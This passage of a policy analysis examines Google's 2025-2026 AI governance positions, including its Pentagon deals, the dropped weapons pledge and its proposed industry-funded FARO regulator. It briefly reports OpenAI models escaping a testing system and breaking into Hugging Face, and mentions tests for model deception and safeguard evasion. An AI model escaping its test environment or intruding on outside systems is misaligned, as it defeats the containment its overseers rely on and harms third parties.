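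In 2026 Google said that it had supported state laws requiring frontier AI frameworks. That is inconsistent with its opposition to SB 1047, which would have required a written safety protocol. It is also hard to reconcile with Google's March 2025 submission, which asked for preemption without an exception for framework laws. If Google did support such laws, SB 53 and the RAISE Act are the most likely ones, and a company can back a state law while hoping a federal one will replace it. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before the final vote. Google's 2026 statement is not evidence that it endorsed either bill before its final vote, and a dated letter to legislators would be much better evidence.

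### Liability and export controls

In its Action Plan submission, Google also sought to narrow developers' liability. It proposed that whoever has the most control over a step in an AI system's life should be responsible for that step. A developer would document how it trained the model and how people can supervise it. The business deploying the model would manage the risks of its own product and monitor it after launch. Google argued that developers often can't see how customers use a model and should not "bear responsibility for misuse by customers or end users".

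That last rule, a flat exclusion for misuse, is broader than the principle behind it. If someone uses a chatbot to write malicious software, a developer that runs the chatbot on its own servers has some control over what happens, because it can filter requests, look for suspicious patterns and close the account. Under Google's principle, the developer should be responsible for the part it controls, but under the exclusion it might not be. The argument for the exclusion is stronger when a business has installed the model on its own machines and the developer can no longer monitor it. In his 2024 Aspen essay, Walker had at least made developers responsible for using reasonable processes.

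The company also asked the US government to oppose foreign disclosure rules that would expose trade secrets or show attackers how to get around a model's protections, and it cited the EU as an example. Walker repeated the trade-secret complaint that July when he announced that Google would sign the Code.

On exports, Google mainly objected to the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025. The rule would have required a license to send certain advanced chips anywhere in the world, including to cloud companies' data centers abroad, with exemptions for some trusted buyers. It would also have put the first US export controls on model weights. Google supported the rule's national security goals but said that it imposed "disproportionate burdens on U.S. cloud service providers". The EMEA Tribune pointed out that Microsoft, which also has a cloud business, had said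 in January that it was "confident" it could comply fully.

Google asked for more money and better technology for the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, along with faster licensing and more cooperation with other governments. It did not ask for an end to the controls. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the AI diffusion rule, the administration announced that it would rescind and replace it. The bureau said it would not enforce the rule in the meantime, according to the law firm Steptoe. Google got the outcome it wanted, though the administration gave its own reasons, citing harm to American innovation and diplomatic relations.

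### The end of the weapons pledge

On February 4, 2025, Google deleted from its AI Principles the list of applications it had ruled out in 2018, including weapons and some kinds of surveillance. James Manyika, a senior vice president, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, announced new principles that day in Google's *Responsible AI*, a post that does not mention weapons. In *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*, Love, Solon and Alba (2025) used screenshots of the old page to confirm the deletion.

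Manyika and Hassabis gave two main reasons. The first was that AI had become a general-purpose technology, and governments and standards bodies now published common frameworks that companies could follow. The second was a global competition for AI leadership, which they thought democracies should win, and they said companies in those democracies should help support national security. They said Google would stay consistent with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights" and judge whether the benefits of each project substantially outweighed its risks.

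The first reason is weak for weapons. The NIST framework they cited helps an organization manage risk but doesn't specify which weapons it should refuse to build, and the EU's AI Act exempts military uses. Competition with authoritarian states is a better reason for doing more defense work, but it doesn't explain why Google needed to drop a clause that ruled out only surveillance that violates international norms.

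The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US rights group, objected in *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) that Google had broken a promise and replaced it with vague language. On February 19, the Office of Senator Markey (2025) complained in a letter to Pichai that the new principles lacked guidelines on what Google would and would not develop, and asked for written answers about the company's plans.

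### Military work in 2026

Google's defense business grew quickly after that. In July 2025 the Pentagon chose Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to develop AI for national security missions (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). Gemini, Google's main family of models, later became available to three million Pentagon personnel on unclassified systems, according to The Next Web.

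On April 27, 2026, Google amended its contract to let the Pentagon use Gemini for classified work. Bloomberg Government's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026) reported that Google signed it at 4 p.m., the same day employees sent Pichai a letter asking him to refuse. The amendment covers "any lawful government purpose". It states that the Pentagon should not use Gemini for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control".

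That restriction is weak. The contract also denies Google any right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making" and apparently requires it to help adjust safety filters at the government's request, according to eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*. The Pentagon would presumably decide what counts as appropriate oversight. The more than 600 employees who had signed the letter argued that on classified systems harmful uses could occur "without our knowledge or the power to stop them", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*. The contract terms support their argument. Google had itself recommended in its March 2025 submission that the government keep its existing limits on national security uses of AI and continue monitoring them.

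Walker defended the deal in a memo to staff on April 28. He wrote that working with governments, including on national security, would "help democracies benefit from responsible technologies", according to The Verge Today's *Google defends allowing US military use of AI for classified operations* (2026), which cited the Financial Times. Manyika and Hassabis had made the same case a year earlier. It addresses the objections of employees who oppose any military work, but not of those who would accept some if Google could enforce limits.

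However, Google had withdrawn in February 2026 from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones, after an internal ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal but exits $100 million drone swarm*. The review process therefore still had some influence without the pledge. The old pledge might have allowed the Gemini deal, because Gemini is a general tool whose principal purpose is not to injure people. Google's decision to enter the drone contest would have been much harder to reconcile with that pledge.

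Employees had less success than in 2018 with Project Maven. Management held firm this time, as Fortune (2026) observed, and on May 1 the Pentagon named Google among eight companies with agreements for AI on classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). In June a Google director resigned over the contracts, as Collins (2026) reported in *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*. In October the DeepMind research engineer Sofia Liguori resigned over current military contracts, not over speculative fears about AI, according to Biddle (2026) in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*. The BBC spoke to several others who had resigned or were about to, according to Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026).

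Alex Turner, a safety researcher who fought the deal from inside the lab, gives the fullest account of the internal argument. He says that senior managers insisted beforehand that Google wouldn't give in to the Pentagon, and that a framework he proposed was not evaluated. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner writes that Hassabis maintained that the AI principles "haven't changed". Hassabis's claim is hard to reconcile with the post he signed in February 2025.

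### The search antitrust case

Walker also invoked American leadership in AI against the Justice Department. In November 2024 the department asked a federal court to make Google sell its Chrome browser, among other remedies for the company's illegal monopoly in online search. In a reply published by Google, *DOJ's staggering proposal would hurt consumers and America's global technological leadership*, Walker argued that the remedies would chill the company's investment in AI, where he said it played a leading role. His argument holds only if weakening Google weakens the United States, but a remedy that helped American rivals build better AI products could strengthen the country.

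In September 2025 Judge Amit Mehta declined to order Google to sell Chrome. He barred Google from exclusive contracts for distributing Search, Chrome, Google Assistant and the Gemini app, and ordered it to share some search data with qualified competitors. Wheeler and Baer (2025) argued in *Google decision demonstrates need to overhaul competition policy for AI era* that the ruling showed a need for new competition policy designed with AI in mind.

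## The 2026 proposal for an industry-funded frontier AI regulator

By the summer of 2026, the US government was intervening in AI releases without settled rules. In June, it froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight with an export-control order, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). OpenAI, hoping to avoid the same treatment, agreed to launch GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted.

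Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026), a white paper from the same month, proposed a more permanent system. A Frontier AI Regulatory Organization (FARO) would oversee the most capable models. Existing law, with some amendments, would cover "widely deployed AI," Google's term for everyday applications, such as chatbots, that run on models below the frontier. The paper is in the company's name, and Walker (2026) introduced it in a short post on June 25. A contributor to Lawfare, a legal and national security publication, had proposed a similar body in April.

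### How FARO would work

FARO would be a self-regulatory organization, a private body that an industry pays for and a government agency supervises. The best-known example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which is overseen by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). FINRA writes rules for US stockbrokers and fines those who break them. Google also cited the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets standards for the power grid, and the board that oversees the auditors of public companies. Another example, the American Medical Association, fits poorly because doctors don't have to join it and are licensed by state boards.

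AI companies would fund FARO, which could pay market salaries to technical experts. Some staff would hold security clearances to work with classified information. The board would include independent directors and industry representatives, but Google did not specify the ratio or say who would appoint them. Google suggested that the Commerce, Treasury or Energy Department supervise FARO. The plan fills a gap in Google's earlier hub-and-spoke approach, which had no regulator for general-purpose AI models that fell outside every sector.

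A company would become a member once it had developed a frontier model, defined at first as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. Google considers this number a poor measure of risk and wants NIST or FARO to replace it promptly with a test of capabilities. The test would measure whether a model could meaningfully help with cyberattacks or give expert-level help in creating chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats.

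The two tests can give different results for models near the computing threshold. A model with one trillion parameters and 17 trillion training tokens would only just meet the first test. With half the training text, the total would drop to about 5.1 × 10^25 operations and the model would no longer meet it. If better data had nonetheless made the model more skilled at writing malicious software, it would meet the second test.

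Suppose that a company finishes training the larger model in March. Under Google's plan, its obligations would work as follows:

1. The company publishes a frontier AI framework. This sets levels of risk and the safeguards for each, and covers the security of model weights, the response to serious incidents, and internal oversight.
2. Once a year, an outside firm conducts a procedural audit, checking whether the company followed its own framework. The auditors work from a predefined set of documents.
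3. The company can fix any faults, or submit a plan for fixing them, before the auditors finalize their report.
4. The final report goes to FARO confidentially.
5. Before releasing a "materially new" frontier model, the company attests to FARO that it followed its framework and applied appropriate standards for testing and reducing risk.
6. If the model advances the state of the art in a sensitive national security field, the company notifies the government and gives it early access.

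Audits and model releases run on separate schedules. If audits happen every January and the company releases a model in April, auditors may not examine the work behind it for nine months. Until then, FARO must rely on the company's own statements. A weak framework can also pass a procedural audit. If the framework requires staff to ask the model 200 biology questions, auditors can confirm that staff asked them, but not that the questions would reveal a dangerous ability. Google did not say what would happen to a company that attested falsely, or whether FARO could block a release.

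Google had already committed to a version of the last step on May 5, when Google DeepMind agreed to let the Commerce Department's testing center, CAISI, evaluate its models before release, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). The June executive order that Google cited for early access contains recommendations but no mandates, according to FedScoop's *Treasury's Bessent backs Trump's AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026).

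### Voluntary audits and binding rules

In his post, Walker wrote that FARO could verify "independent, voluntary audits". The white paper is less clear about whether audits would be voluntary. Google wrote that laboratories "could" hire auditors, but it described the organizations FARO would be modeled on as bodies that "write and enforce binding rules on their members". It also wrote that developers could later "be required" to submit their AI models to substantive audits against technical standards.

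These statements are compatible if audits start as voluntary and become compulsory once standards exist. That is probably what Google meant, but it gave no date or trigger for the change and did not say who would decide. In a July 28 interview on Lawfare's podcast *Scaling Laws* (Frazier and Walker, 2026), Walker compared FARO's approval to a "good housekeeping seal". A manufacturer can sell a product without such a seal, whereas a brokerage that deals with the public generally has to join FINRA. Whether audits are compulsory matters most for developers that don't want one, and those developers may well be the ones that most need it.

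On July 14, Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed his own version of an industry-funded standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He was more specific about how compliance would become mandatory. He wrote the essay under his own name and stepped down as chief executive three weeks later, Nolan (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*.

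| | Google's white paper | Hassabis's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Which models count | 10^26 operations at first, then capabilities | Scores on benchmarks that the body regularly updates |
| Board | Independent directors and industry, in no stated ratio | An independent majority, as he told Axios |
| Before release | The company attests that it followed its framework | The company shares the model for testing, up to 30 days ahead |
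| Later | Substantive audits could become compulsory | A model must pass to enter the US market |
| If risks grow | No provision for a slowdown | The body could coordinate a slowdown among developers |

Hassabis differed mainly in wanting the body to examine the model itself from the beginning. Its staff would look for dangerous skills, signs of deception and attempts to get around safeguards. They would eventually write secret tests, so that developers could not train a model to pass them. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) described the voluntary period as "at least 30 days", but Hassabis wrote "up to 30 days". His wording is weaker, because a developer could comply by sharing a model two days before launch.

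Hassabis told Axios that he had briefed the Trump administration and wanted the body running before the end of the year. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed the idea, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman both called it thoughtful. But Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted a federal agency, modeled on the aviation regulator, that could block a release from the agency's first day. Altman preferred an international forum like the International Atomic Energy Agency.

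### The critics and Walker's answers

Most of the July criticism targeted Hassabis's essay, though much of it applies to FARO too. Critics mainly worried that companies would control a regulator they paid for, and Kahn found support for this worry in FINRA's record. FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted" but labeled none in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises securities litigators, identified at least 13 that it thought deserved the label. Brad Bennett, a former FINRA enforcement chief, has said that some large firms find it cheaper to pay occasional fines than to comply.

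Frazier raised a similar concern with Walker. Frazier also raised the opposite concern, that FINRA had grown so close to the SEC that an AI version might become slow and bureaucratic. Walker called these "the right set of questions" and said FARO's designers should learn from earlier bodies about boards, tools and incentives. He then returned to the need for experts who could keep standards up to date, but proposed no specific protection against capture.

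Gregory Gondwe, a media scholar at the University of Alabama, responded to Google's paper six days after the podcast. *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* (Gondwe, 2026) proposes a public-interest majority on FARO's board, legally required funding with an independent administrator, and limits on staff moving between FARO and the companies. FARO could adopt all of these and still pay experts well, so Walker's point about expertise is no reason to reject them.

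The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio accepted the practical case for starting with voluntary rules, but told Hassabis's supporters that "we absolutely need a clear and precise roadmap" to mandatory ones. He also wanted independent audits, which Google's paper includes. Walker gave no such roadmap in the interview, but he explained the delay by saying that there is no consensus yet on what the standards should be. The lack of consensus justifies waiting to enforce a technical standard, but it doesn't justify waiting to require an audit of a framework that the company wrote itself.

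Frazier also asked whether FARO was too modest after OpenAI's models had escaped a testing system and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Walker replied that FARO would complement classified government testing and that light rules would keep American models competitive. Under the plan, a company would attest to its safety work before releasing a model, but OpenAI was still testing these models when they broke into Hugging Face. Only the framework and the annual audit could address the risk of harm during testing, and the audit might come months later.

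Google argued that publishing audit reports could expose security flaws and intellectual property. Gondwe suggested public summaries, with narrow exceptions for real security risks and trade secrets. Summaries would address most of Google's concern, since readers could learn that a company had skipped a promised test without learning how to attack its model. Walker did not discuss audit confidentiality on the podcast.

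Google also hopes that other countries will automatically accept models that FARO has verified. Gondwe objected that governments in Africa, Latin America and Asia would then adopt standards they had little part in writing. For example, a regulator focused on American security might neglect models that fail in local languages. Walker had already told Frazier that work in the United States and abroad could proceed in parallel, through international standards organizations, and that American companies should help lead because most leading developers are American. He explained how a US standard might spread, but not how other countries would influence it.

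Frazier opened the episode by asking whether FARO would be constitutional, but did not ask Walker about it. US courts have generally let private bodies exercise regulatory power only under an agency's supervision, so a FARO that was more independent of government would be easier to challenge.

### Existing law for widely deployed AI

For everyday AI, Google applied its rule of regulating "outputs, not inputs". Gondwe thought this would miss harms that build up gradually. An employer might use AI to rank applicants, assign shifts and recommend dismissals. Together, these uses could reduce workers' power even if no single decision broke the law.

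Google nevertheless asked for firmer legal duties on children's use of chatbots than on frontier AI. It wanted federal law to require chatbots to remind children regularly that they are not talking to a person. Companies would also have to filter out sexual and romantic content, avoid encouraging emotional dependency, and drop game-like rewards that lead to unhealthy use. If a user raised suicide or self-harm, the chatbot would have to pause and show crisis resources.

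Google also wanted Congress to require watermarks and tamper-resistant records of origin for AI-generated media. It named its own watermark, SynthID, and the C2PA standard it helped develop, so such a law would favor technology it already uses. It opposed putting visible labels on everything, arguing that labels on trivial edits such as red-eye removal would tire people and that people might assume anything without a label was real.

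On jobs, Google asked for better labor data and public support for on-the-job training. It also said the government might need to strengthen unemployment insurance, possibly with the portable benefits Google had sought in 2023 and broader wage insurance, which makes up part of the lost pay when someone takes a lower-paid job. But Google would have the government wait for evidence that AI was raising unemployment. By then many people could already be out of work, and changes to benefits take time to pass and put into effect.

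On energy, it asked for faster permits, new transmission lines and a building program on the scale of the interstate highways. Google argued that data centers can lower household bills by sharing the fixed costs of the grid. If a grid has fixed costs of $100 million a year and delivers 1,000 gigawatt-hours, those costs come to 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A data center that uses another 250 gigawatt-hours lowers that to 8 cents. But if serving the data center adds $50 million a year in shared costs, the figure rises to 12 cents.

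The argument therefore depends on data centers paying the costs they add. Google had signed the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge, which commits companies to cover those costs, and wanted Congress to make the pledge's provisions law. That would address electricity bills but not Gondwe's concern about the water, land and other local resources that data centers use.

### Copyright, from the white paper to Singapore

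In the white paper, Google argued that training AI on public web pages is fair use under US copyright law, and compared it to an art student learning from a walk through a gallery. Website owners could opt out with machine-readable settings. Courts and platforms would deal with outputs that copy a particular work, mainly through the usual notice-and-takedown process.

Walker (2026) made the same case in Singapore on August 26, in *Google at the Global Forum on Intellectual Property*, and extended it to grounding, asking for a "broad right to train and ground" paired with the opt-out. Grounding means looking up sources, such as current web pages, to make an answer more accurate. In June, Google had claimed fair use for training and mentioned grounding only as an area where it was testing partnerships with websites. Adding grounding matters to publishers because a chatbot that summarizes today's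 news can take readers from the site that reported it.

Walker said that requiring a commercial license for every public item used in training "would end AI innovation". He praised the copyright exceptions in Singapore, Japan and the EU. These do not all fit the balance he proposed, since the EU lets rights holders opt out of commercial data mining while Singapore's exception has no opt-out. His claim that copyright "has always focused on outputs, not inputs" is too simple. Copyright restricts the making of copies, and developers copy works to train on them, so Google needs a fair use argument for training.

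Gondwe had objected three weeks earlier that an opt-out favors the stronger party. A freelance journalist or a small African publisher may not learn that a developer is using their work until after the training is finished, if at all. In Singapore, Walker listed Google's opt-out tools and said that clear rules make commercial deals easier, but he did not address creators who don't know about the tools or lack the bargaining power to get a deal. He treated deepfakes of real people as a separate issue and supported US bills against unauthorized digital replicas, because copyright protects works, not a person's identity.

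### The Treasury plan and the White House accord

The administration was soon considering a body much like FARO. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC, and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles was reviewing it, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). ThinkAdvisor's *U.S. Considers Creating FINRA-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported on July 21 that President Trump had not yet seen the plan. It was unclear who would pay for the body and what tests it would run. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) said the plan was reportedly still under consideration on September 3.

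The next formal step was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that Sundar Pichai signed on September 29. On December 3, the White House announced that Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

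Outside auditing is the element of FARO that appears most clearly in these commitments. The standards for internal controls suggest that auditors will begin with company procedures, as Google proposed. The deadlines do not provide for an industry-funded regulator, a capability test for membership or an attestation before each release. Anthropic and OpenAI had published their own proposals in June, so Pichai's signature does not show that the accord came from Google's paper.

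### The transfer of DeepMind's responsibility team

In late August, while arguing for independent checks on AI companies, Google told staff that it was moving about 90 of its safety specialists into Walker's organization. Erin Woo first reported the move in The Wall Street Journal, which had reviewed an internal email, according to *Google moves DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility team* (Drecksler, 2026). The team tests Google's models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and studies the psychological effects of chatbots. DIGITIMES reported that the move was part of a wider reorganization in early September.

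Staff told managers that the change would weaken their independence and let them see less of what the Gemini teams were building. Some asked to join research groups that were staying in DeepMind, but Google refused. The company replied that bringing its responsibility teams closer together would help them shape safety across its models and products.

Testers should arguably be separate from the people who want to launch a model, and Walker's organization already handles risk and compliance. But it also lobbies governments on how strictly to regulate Google's models, so bad test results could weaken its arguments. FARO's procedural audits would not remove this conflict, because the auditors would rely largely on the company's documents.

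Google had also given the opposite reason for an earlier reorganization. In April 2024, it moved Responsible AI teams from its research division into DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled", according to Google's *Building for our AI future*. The staff who objected in 2026 were worried about losing that closeness, though the teams may not be the same.
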